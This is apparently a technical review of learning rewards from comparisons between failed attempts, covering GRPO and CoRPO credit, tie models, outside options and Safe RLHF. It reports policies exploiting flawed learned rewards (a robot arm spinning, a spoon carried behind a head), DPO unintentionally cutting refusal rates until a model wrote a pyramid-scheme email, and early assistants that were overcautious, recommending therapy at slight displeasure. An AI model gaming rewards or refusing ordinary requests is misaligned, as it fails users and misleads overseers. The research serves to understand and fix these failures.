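An OLMo 2 model with 1B parameters gained 4.8 points on average when trained on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge. When trained on the same prompts with answers from a single pair of models, it lost 0.14 points on average across the pairs that Curci and colleagues tried. This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu result, where a single pair matched data from many models. The students and most of the pairs were different, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. Drawing answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most students. With more models, fewer habits of style correlate with the label, so the student has less to learn from a pair of answers besides which one is better.

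## The view that comparing failures rewards the wrong things

Suppose two programs fail their tests. One crashes and the other returns an empty list, and a judge prefers the second because it at least runs. The judge may well be right, but a policy that learns from many such labels could end up writing useless programs that return empty lists. People who hold this view accept that comparing two failures gives the policy a direction. They doubt that the direction leads to success, even when judges always pick the better answer rather than one that is merely more persuasive.

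### Positive credit for a failed attempt

The simplest version of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at one prompt and scores −1.0, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.4, where any score below zero is a failure. GRPO subtracts the group's average (−0.8) from each score and often divides the result by the standard deviation (about 0.23).

| Score | Minus the average | After dividing by the spread | Minus a threshold of 0 |
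|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.85 | −1.0 |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.43 | −0.9 |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.43 | −0.9 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.71 | −0.4 |

The last attempt failed, but training makes it more likely. Its advantage of 1.7 is about as large as the one a real success gets when two attempts in eight pass. (Something similar happens without any training when a system samples several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one, however bad it is.)

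This can only happen if failures get different scores. If a verifier gives every failure 0 and every success 1, no failure can score above its group's average. The problem arises with partial credit, or with a reward model that scores every attempt on a continuous scale.

Garg and Venkatesh (2025) showed in *The Peril of Preference* that failures do get positive credit in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions in which one was right and the other wrong. The model rates each solution from −2 (very confident that it is wrong) to 2 (very confident that it is right). The reward is 1 or 0.5 for rating the right solution higher, −1 for a tie or for rating the wrong solution slightly higher, and −2 for rating it much higher. In one example, the model rated a wrong program above a right one and scored −1. The group's average was −1.125, so this mistake got an advantage of +0.125.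 Seven attempts at −1 and one at −2 would produce that average, and then seven wrong judgements would all get positive credit because the eighth was worse. In a batch of 512 attempts from early in GRPO training, 18% were failures with a positive advantage.

### Raising the baseline

Garg and Venkatesh's remedy is Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), which changes the number that training subtracts from each score:

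baseline = max(acceptance threshold, group average).

While the group's average is below the threshold, CoRPO subtracts the threshold, as in the last column of the table. Every failure then gets a negative advantage, with the least bad one closest to zero. Once the average passes the threshold, CoRPO subtracts the average, as GRPO does, but without the division. An acceptable attempt then gets a negative advantage if the rest of its group is better. Garg and Venkatesh also tried always subtracting the threshold, but that gives positive credit to every acceptable attempt and leaves little pressure to improve on it.

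They compared the two methods on judging code and judging mathematics. In the results below, "at least one" is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was right, and "average" is the share of all attempts that were right.

| Trained on | Tested on | At least one, GRPO | At least one, CoRPO | Average, GRPO | Average, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
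| Code | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it was trained on and slightly better on the other kind. The differences are small. A gain of 1.3 points on the mathematics test is about two of its 157 problems. CoRPO was also slower to improve on hard coding problems, where failures are most common. Halfway through training on code, it solved 75.6% of them in at least one attempt, against 87.0% for GRPO. By the end the two were nearly level, at 80.9% and 81.7%, because CoRPO had improved and GRPO had got worse by about the same amount.

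Another reason to doubt that CoRPO stops training from favouring the less bad failure is that probabilities must add up to one. If training pushes several answers down, the one it pushes least can still become more likely. Suppose the four attempts in the first table are the only possible answers and are equally likely. One update then changes each answer's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to the answer's advantage minus the average advantage. For the last answer, that difference is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 under GRPO without the division and −0.4 − (−0.8) = 0.4 under CoRPO, and the two methods' updates are identical for the other answers too.

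A language model has far more possible answers than the few it samples, so a single CoRPO update also moves probability towards answers it hasn't tried. But subtracting a fixed number from every score doesn't change the average update, which is a standard result in reinforcement learning. So if a prompt is so hard that no group's average reaches the threshold, CoRPO's updates, averaged over many groups, push the policy in the same direction as those of GRPO without the division. CoRPO's benefits probably come from prompts on which some groups reach the threshold and others don't. The results fit this, since the average share of correct attempts differed most between the two methods on problems of medium difficulty, in all four combinations of training and test.

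Defenders of comparing failures can also question whether giving a failure positive credit is a fault. A model that is slightly confident in the wrong program is arguably closer to the right judgement than one that is very confident in it. If the partial scores track closeness to success, crediting the best failure is how the policy learns to succeed. *From Absolute to Relative* goes further and proposes replacing absolute scores with a ranking of the attempts in each group, partly because groups with identical scores give the policy no learning signal, and partly because the range of reward models' scores is too unstable for a group average to mean much. That instability would also make a fixed threshold hard to apply.

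An absolute mark doesn't guarantee that training rewards the right thing either. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a correct answer can be a guess. If one attempt in 16 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them are right. On a question with four options, random guessing would get four out of 16 right on average, so a lone success may well be luck, yet it gets very large credit. When the researchers gave every success the same credit, a small model averaged 36.6 on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.2 with GRPO, though it did worse on two of the four tests with open answers.

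### Features that go with success in the data but don't cause it

A reward model can predict almost every preference correctly and still be bad to train a policy on. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) on three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to produce behaviour of varying quality. This gave them 324 runs and 52,326 pairs, which they labelled using the true reward. They trained a reward model on the labels and a new policy on the reward model.

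| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model scored the poor policy above the good one, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm was not at fault. On the reaching task, the model gave the poor policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, when their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

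The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, states with high speed had slightly higher rewards, and the reward model had learned to give a small reward for speed. The policy then found speeds far beyond any in the data, where the small reward per unit of speed added up to a large one. On the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards also moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward backward movement, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

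This is *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on something that goes along with success in the data but doesn't cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a known problem with agents in the video game CoinRun. The coin they should collect is always on the right during training, so they can learn to run right instead.

This confusion differs from the problem of a feature that never varies, like "cup placed" for a robot that never places the cup. Here the relevant features did vary, and the data included successful runs by the expert. Data from a cold start would probably make the confusion worse, because if the spoon never reaches the mouth, no pair can include a run in which it goes too far.

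Scratching was the hardest task to repair. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to recognise a scratch, which requires the tool to touch the right spot, move along the skin and not press too hard. Yet adding more data, enlarging the reward model and removing irrelevant inputs each failed to produce a successful policy. An extra input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched helped a great deal. At a cold start, however, that input would be zero in every run, so comparisons would not change its weight.

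An experiment by Tien and colleagues is direct evidence against simply throwing away pairs of failures. They simulated a judge who skips a pair whenever both runs fall below a certain reward. The reward model trained on this judge's answers was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on every pair, but it produced a far worse policy. This is plausibly because a policy passes through many bad states during training, and a reward model that was never trained to rank them can easily give one of them a high score.

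The amount of confusion to expect also depends on the task. Tien and colleagues tried a fourth simulated robot, a two-legged runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for a poor policy than for a good one. With 7,140 it was about equal for the two, and with 52,326 it was clearly higher for the good one. A reward model has less to get wrong when a single quantity determines quality from the worst attempts to the best, and learning from a gap between failures also looks most promising on such tasks.

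The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, which worked for Christiano and colleagues. Tien and colleagues tried it in a preliminary experiment with 50 rounds. In each round they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and trained the reward model and policy a little further. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model remained accurate on test pairs. A longer or better-designed process might have worked, but new comparisons don't reliably solve the problem.

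### When both answers become less likely

Training on a preference with DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, because DPO's loss depends only on how much the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed. Suppose a model initially gives the preferred answer 40%, the rejected answer 40% and all other answers 20%, and training changes these to 20%, 2% and 78%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 (with β, the strength of the penalty, at 0.1), even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often. The label doesn't indicate whether the answers that gained probability are better or worse.

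Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They consider it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the winner, such as the same word spelled differently, and catastrophic if it goes to something much worse. In their smallest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 40 percentage points, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to a lower-case "no".

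The explanation is geometric. A language model represents every word by a list of numbers, and a word becomes more likely as the model's internal state lines up better with that list. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first entry measures how affirmative a word is and the second how emphatic:

- "Yes" = (1, 0)
- "No" = (−1, 0)
- "Never" = (−1.2, 1)

Training the internal state to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it along the difference between their word lists, (0.2, −1). Meaning that two answers share cancels out in their difference, so most of this direction means "less emphatic". A small part means "more affirmative", because "No" is slightly less negative than "Never". If the word lists stay fixed, each word's logit changes in proportion to the dot product of its list with this direction, which is 0.2 for "Yes", −0.2 for "No" and −1.24 for "Never". "No" therefore gains on "Never", as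 intended, but "Yes" gains on both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. Let H₊ be the sum of these states over the words of the preferred answer and H₋ the sum over the rejected one. The score is

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²,

and a higher value predicts more displacement. They tested the prediction by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost. Counting how many edits would turn one answer into the other was no use as a predictor.

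In their main experiment, they took two models that already refused most harmful requests and had each write two answers to each of several hundred such requests. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer refusals, with a reward model picking the winner when both answers were refusals or neither was. The training was meant only to make the models refuse more, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on requests held back from training fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama had refused twice to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after being trained to prefer one refusal to the other.

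In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, which count as successes in this experiment, so most of the data did not compare failures. But Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals, and the refusal rate fell in both cases. The cause is the similarity of the answers, whether both succeed or both fail. This is still a problem for the cold start, since a weak policy's attempts at the same prompt probably often fail in the same way.

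Razin and colleagues found three ways to prevent the fall in refusals. They could add an SFT term for the preferred answer to the loss, use pairs of answers from various models that people had labelled as one refusal and one non-refusal, or train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length. Training on that 5% raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred answers still lost probability, which must have gone mostly to other refusals. But 5% of this dataset is fewer than 20 pairs, and when the researchers kept more than 15%, refusal rates fell again. A filter this strict would discard most comparisons between two failures.

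A fall in both probabilities isn't necessarily harmful when both answers are failures, since ideally a policy would produce neither. The harm depends on where the probability goes. For a harmful request with two harmful answers, it could go to a refusal or to a third harmful answer, and the experiment suggests that it often doesn't go to refusals. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO usually improves general ability, which suggests that displacement is often benign. Displacement is also less of a threat when engineers train a separate reward model and use it to score the policy's new answers. If the probability of "Yes" rises, the policy will start to produce it, and the reward model can give it a low score, provided that it has learned to rate that answer as bad.

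### Choosing the more harmful answer

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a related problem that Anthropic met when it trained an early assistant. The company collected about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness, in which workers asked the model for help and chose the better answer. It also collected about 44,000 on harmlessness, in which workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* answer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same kind of procedure, in which a reward model then learns to give more harmful answers lower scores.

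For a single pair, it makes no difference whether a worker picks the more harmful answer or the less harmful one, because in the Bradley–Terry model one choice is the reverse of the other. But the choice affects later comparisons, because the conversation continues from the chosen answer. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so by the later ones the model had already given the worse answer several times. The workers also had no way to record that both answers were unacceptable. They could say how strongly they preferred one, but Anthropic left out pairs with the weakest preference, which could exclude pairs of equally harmful answers.

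The data showed the model what to avoid but not what a very good answer would look like. Anthropic's researchers wanted an assistant that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Beyond the first turn, however, the data had no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful requests. A flat refusal was much easier to learn and was enough for a very good harmlessness score. Many of the early policies were too cautious, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range found in the comparisons, where the data provided little further guidance.

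The data also conflicted with the goal of being helpful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance at predicting which answer people found more helpful, and one trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance on harmlessness. So the qualities that made an answer less harmful tended to make it less helpful too. Critics of comparing failures would expect this, although the two aims would conflict somewhat however one collected the data.

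These comparisons did achieve their basic purpose. The researchers expected the over-cautious policies to be very hard to provoke into harmful behaviour. A refusal is an acceptable answer to many harmful requests, so the policy did improve from bad answers to acceptable ones, but it lacked comparisons that would have taught it to give good ones. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the over-caution without changing the harmlessness data.

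Anthropic's researchers planned to later ask workers to choose the best answer instead of the most harmful one, so that conversations would move in a better direction. They knew this could be difficult because, in early versions of the task, having to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer had confused some workers so much that they often made mistakes.

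## The view that judges need a way to say "both are bad"

A judge who compares two useless programs can truthfully say which one is better, but usually can't add that neither works. Some researchers think this is the main problem with comparing failures. On their view, the comparison is sound and a reward model can learn from it. It only lacks a zero point, which judges could supply if they could also answer "both are bad".

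Judges need an option that specifically means "both are bad". Many labelling forms, including the one Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, already allow ties, but a tie doesn't provide a zero point.

### What a tie adds

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties, but statisticians extended it to allow them decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that judges can't notice very small differences, and declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than some amount α. Write d for the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B). The *Rao–Kupper model* is then

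P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

In the Bradley–Terry model, A's chance of winning divided by B's is always e^d. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule, and Davidson (1970) wanted to keep it. The *Davidson model* makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)), P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins).

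The constants α and ν control how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assumed that evenly matched answers tie half the time, which makes e^α equal to 3 and ν equal to 1. The models then give these probabilities:

| Difference d | Bradley–Terry: A wins | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: A wins | Davidson: tie |
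|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

In training, a tie pulls the two rewards together. Allowing ties also makes a win more informative, because the judge could have declared a tie and didn't. If the reward model gives two answers the same reward, a win pushes their rewards apart with a force of 0.75 under the Rao–Kupper model, compared with 0.5 under Bradley–Terry.

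Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when judges would like to declare a tie but have to pick a winner. They assume that the judges pick at random. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices then learns too small a difference, even with unlimited data:

learned difference = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ], where θ = e^α.

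When θ is 5, a true difference of 1 comes out as 0.58. The error never reverses the order of two answers, and at this θ it never exceeds 0.96.

Liu and colleagues correct for the error by solving this equation during training. The correction raised the accuracy of a very small model, trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger, 2.8B-parameter model also improved. Two language models acting as judges preferred its answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

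They also tried training on ties directly. They had no human data with ties, so they asked the same two models whether the answers in each of Anthropic's roughly 160,000 pairs were "equally good". Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, so the labels depended heavily on which model was used. DPO with the Rao–Kupper model beat ordinary DPO by more as the share of ties in the training data grew, and it won clearly when every pair was a tie. But that last result mainly suggests that ordinary DPO on these pairs did harm, because training with the Rao–Kupper model on nothing but ties should leave the policy unchanged. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every difference in implicit reward is zero, and a tie then produces no update.

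Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in DPO on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a 7B model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the trained model worse. When they added the tied pairs using either tie model, the trained model did about as well as with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference policy.

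The tie models were also better at recognising ties among new translations. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs, reward differences identified 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of tied ones. With the Rao–Kupper model and ties in the training data, the figures were 74.5% and 71.7%. Training on ties can therefore keep a model from learning preferences that aren't there, although it didn't improve the translations.

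None of this helps identify the zero point, because every formula above depends only on d. Two answers tie half the time whether both have rewards of −2 or both have rewards of 2.

### An option to reject everything

The outside option comes from economics, where a model of which car people buy also has to account for people who don't buy one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use an outside option to give reward models a zero point.

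They assume that a judge values answer i at R̃(i) plus some random noise, and values rejecting everything at C plus some random noise. C is the acceptance threshold for the prompt. The judge picks whichever option has the highest value. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two options, then

P(choose i) = e^R̃(i) / (e^C + Σ e^R̃(j)),

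where the sum runs over all the answers on offer. Now divide the top and bottom by e^C, and write R(i) for R̃(i) − C, the answer's value relative to the threshold:

P(choose i) = e^R(i) / (1 + Σ e^R(j)), P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^R(j)).

Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

R(i) = log[ P(choose i) / P(reject all) ].

The reward is now the log-odds that a judge chooses the answer over rejecting everything. It is positive if the answer is acceptable and negative if it isn't. Adding a constant to every reward would change how often judges reject everything, so the data determine the constant.

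Take one pair of answers with rewards of −2 and −1, and another pair with rewards of 1 and 2.

| Model | Rewards | Worse answer chosen | Better answer chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −2 and −1 | 27% | 73% | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 1 and 2 | 27% | 73% | – |
| Outside option | −2 and −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Outside option | 1 and 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The outside option leaves the ranking unchanged. Among judges who choose an answer, 73% still choose the better one in both pairs. With the option, we also learn that most judges would accept neither answer in the first pair.

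The threshold C can differ between prompts, since people tolerate small errors in a story that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer. Rho and Lee train the reward model to learn R directly instead of estimating C separately, so the outside option fixes the arbitrary constant for every prompt. This assumes that judges apply a reasonably steady threshold, which they may not do over a long project.

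Rejections can also put answers that no judge has compared on the same scale. In the earlier example of a robot that should put a cup on a shelf, holding the cup is worth 3 and placing it is worth 6. If judges accept anything worth more than 5, the two outcomes score −2 and 1 relative to the threshold. Suppose the robot fails every time until an update and succeeds every time afterwards, so that no pair contains both outcomes. Ordinary comparisons can't show how much more placing the cup is worth than holding it, because judges choose each clip half the time before and after the update. With an outside option, they reject both clips 79% of the time when the robot holds the cup in both, and 16% of the time when it places the cup in both. The reward model can learn from these rates that placing the cup is worth 3 more than holding it.

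But the robot has to succeed sometimes. If it never places the cup, the weight on "cup placed" stays at zero even when the reward model has a zero point. The model would then correctly score a held cup at −2 but wrongly score a placed cup at −4, ranking the placed cup below the held one.

It also doesn't change policy training in the usual setup, where adding a constant to the rewards has no effect. It does help with decisions that need an absolute standard, such as which failures should get negative credit in a method like CoRPO, so the view is more modest than it first appears.

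### What a rejection leaves out

A judge who rejects both answers doesn't record which one was better. For the pair with rewards of −2 and −1, this happens two thirds of the time. Only a third of the judgements contain a ranking, so estimating the gap takes about three times as many judgements as it would with forced choices, for the same precision. With rewards of −6 and −5, judges would reject both answers more than 99% of the time, and a thousand judgements would contain only about nine rankings.

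This is a serious drawback at a cold start. People who think the gap between two failures is enough to learn from would object, fairly, that the outside option discards the only useful information available. The simple remedy is to ask the judge both which answer is better and whether either is acceptable. That takes more time but preserves both kinds of information.

Rho and Lee's formula can also go wrong when the answers are similar. It treats the noise in each answer's value as independent, so every additional answer is another chance to please the judge. The formula predicts that a judge who sees one answer with a reward of −1 will reject it 73% of the time, but that a judge who sees ten such answers will reject them all only 21% of the time. That is plausible if the ten answers fail in different ways, but not if they are near copies, which a weak policy may well produce. Rho and Lee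 consider the independence assumption tolerable for their purposes, and say tasks with correlated answers need a more complicated model.

### Picking the best of 32 answers

The experiment in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* is about choosing answers for users, not training a policy. In Best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to a prompt and shows the one with the highest predicted reward. Generating more answers usually improves the one shown, but on a hard prompt it also gives the reward model more chances to overrate a failure.

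Suppose every answer to a prompt is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores 2% of them above zero. With one answer, the chance that a bad answer passes is 2%. With 32 independent answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%. To compensate, Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the number of answers grows. They choose the threshold τ so that the best of N answers passes as rarely as a single answer passes at zero:

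F(τ)^N = F(0),

where F(τ) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score τ or less. In the example, F(0) is 0.98, and for 32 answers τ has to be so high that only about 0.06% of single answers exceed it.

Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews. They trained a very small language model (270 million parameters) to continue reviews in a positive tone, and gave it the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, scoring each continuation from −1 to 1, with anything above zero counted as acceptable. A simulated judge added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and the outside option, then chose among the three. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

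With a single answer per prompt, the reward model approved 104 bad answers. When it picked the best of 32, the winners were better on average, but it approved 210 bad answers. Rho and Lee then generated the answers in two batches of 16 and stopped after the first if its best answer passed the threshold. They tried this with a threshold of zero and with higher thresholds of 0.599 after 16 answers and 0.748 after 32.

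| | Best of 32 | Two batches, threshold of zero | Two batches, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers approved | 210 | 225 | 63 |
| Bad answers withheld | 177 | 192 | 336 |
| Good answers approved | 1,539 | 1,510 | 1,053 |
| Good answers withheld | 74 | 73 | 548 |

The raised thresholds cut the number of approved bad answers by 70%, but they also increased the share of good answers withheld from 5% to 34%. Because the system approved far fewer answers overall, the share of approved answers that were bad fell by only about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%. With a threshold of zero, the system approved slightly more bad answers than ordinary Best-of-32, though it was 22% faster. So the improvement came from raising the thresholds, not from the zero point alone.

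The zero point still mattered, because a single threshold for all prompts would have no clear meaning without it. But the experiment compares ways of using one reward model, so it doesn't test whether a model trained on ordinary comparisons, with a threshold set afterwards on a few hundred labelled answers, would have done as well.

The setting is also narrow. The simulated judge follows exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, and quality means only a positive tone. The judge is so noisy that it accepts one of two continuations 42% of the time even when both have the worst possible score. Rho and Lee also used the reward model to find the hard prompts on which they based the thresholds. A prompt on which the model consistently overrates failures would not look hard, so the thresholds would protect users least on the prompts where they most need protection.

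### Why rebalancing the votes moves the threshold

Early in training, most of the votes may be rejections. Engineers often even out lopsided data before training a model, for example by dropping some of the commonest labels. Rho and Lee warn against doing so here. If Q is the true share of votes for an option and H is its share after rebalancing, the learned reward becomes

R′(i) = R(i) + log[H(i)/Q(i)] − log[H(0)/Q(0)],

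where 0 stands for the outside option. Suppose every pair has rewards of −2 and −1 and appears in random order. Judges then reject both answers 67% of the time and choose each position about 17% of the time. If an engineer rebalances the data so that each of the three options makes up a third, every reward goes up by 1.38. The better answer now scores 0.38 instead of −1. It looks acceptable, although judges chose to reject everything nearly three times as often as they chose it. Dropping every rejection removes the zero point altogether.

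Giving rare labels more weight in the loss has the same effect as changing how often they appear. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the formula for a yes-or-no prediction. If the true probability of "yes" is q and the two labels have weights w₁ and w₀, the best prediction under the weighted loss is

w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

With four times as much weight on "acceptable" as on "unacceptable", an answer that judges would accept 27% of the time gets a predicted acceptance rate of 60%. In principle, an engineer who knows the weights can reverse the shift. Gans points out that this is less reliable in practice, because training usually includes penalties that pull predictions towards the middle and don't scale with the weights.

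The warning applies only to selecting data by how judges voted. If engineers collect more pairs from a better policy, the share of rejections falls because the answers have changed, and the threshold stays the same.

### Ties and rejections together

On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, a visitor who compares two models can vote for either one, for a tie, or for a tie in which both are bad. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a formula for all four votes, called the *grounded Rao–Kupper model*.

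Their system reads a prompt and predicts how well each of 130 language models would do on it. Each model gets a coefficient β, which is like a reward except that it belongs to a model on a given prompt and not to a particular answer. They then imagine an additional "bad" model whose coefficient is always zero. Write φ for e^β, and let λ, which is at least 1, control how common ordinary ties are:

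P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(B wins) = φ_B / (φ_B + λφ_A + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins) − P(both bad).

The formula for a tie in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* leaves out the chance that B wins. This seems to be a slip, since the four probabilities have to add up to one, so the last line above takes the tie as the remainder. With λ at 3, the model gives:

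| Coefficients of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −2 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 78.7% |
| −2 and −1 | 6.0% | 20.7% | 6.7% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 10.5% | 44.7% | 35.8% | 9.0% |
| 2 and 2 | 24.2% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 6.3% |

An ordinary tie model gives the first and last rows the same chance of a tie. Under this one, two equally bad models mostly get "both bad" votes, while two equally good ones mostly tie or split the wins. If λ is 1, ordinary ties disappear and the formula becomes the one Rho and Lee later used for two answers.

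Frick and colleagues conclude that a coefficient reflects a model's absolute quality, not just its standing against other models. They trained their systems on up to 1.5 million votes. A router that used the predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable model reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. However, choosing the best model requires only the differences between coefficients, so the router's success is not evidence for the zero point. The zero point would matter if the router could also decline to answer.

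### Marking each answer as well as comparing them

*Safe RLHF* (2023) shows a way to get a zero point without losing the ranking. Judges compare two answers for harmlessness, and the data also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. A *cost model*, which works like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful answers, trains on both. Its loss, which *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out in full, is

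loss = −log σ(c(worse) − c(better)) − log σ(s₁ c(worse)) − log σ(s₂ c(better)),

where c is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. *Safe RLHF* interprets them as further comparisons, in which each answer competes against an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

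Two unsafe answers with costs of 3 and 1 give a total loss of 0.49, of which the comparison contributes 0.13. If the cost model lowers both costs by 4, to −1 and −3, the comparison still contributes 0.13, but the total rises to 4.49 because the model now scores both answers as safe. The data therefore determine the level of the costs as well as the gap between them, and the judge has still recorded which unsafe answer is worse. The policy then trains to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a fixed limit.

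*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes this approach, pointing out that the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of marks. Four answers to one prompt give six comparisons and four marks, while nine answers give 36 comparisons and nine marks. Every comparison requires one answer to have the higher cost, even when both are harmless. In two examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave harmless answers costs of 0.80 and 0.70, which are on the unsafe side of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead proposes a classifier that evaluates each answer separately.

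The criticism seems to be more about the balance between comparisons and safety marks than about the principle of combining them. Costs of −3 and −1 rank two harmless answers while still counting both as safe, so the two kinds of label don't contradict each other. But a cost model that trains mostly on comparisons may rank answers well and put the zero in the wrong place. The same could happen with failures if frequent comparisons push the better of two unacceptable answers above the threshold. A natural remedy would be to give the marks more weight relative to the comparisons. If safe and unsafe marks get the same weight, this wouldn't move the threshold the way rebalancing does.

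### When developers throw the pairs away

Some labelling forms let judges reject both answers, but the developers then leave those rejections out of training. For Nvidia's dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people compared each pair of answers. Six of their seven options recorded a preference for one answer, from slight to strong. The seventh was "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Wang and colleagues left out an option for two equally good answers to discourage people from avoiding a choice.

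They excluded the "neither" votes, which removed the evidence about the threshold. They also excluded the 22% of pairs on which people's preferences averaged out to about zero, which a tie model could have used.

The dataset does contain some absolute judgements, because people also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. The ratings and comparisons complemented each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which supports the idea that comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues also found that training a reward model to predict the ratings before training it on the comparisons raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.7% with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and from 92.7% to 93.7% with a version that gave strong preferences more weight.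 RewardBench only tests whether a model ranks two answers correctly, so these gains don't show whether the model can also identify acceptable answers.

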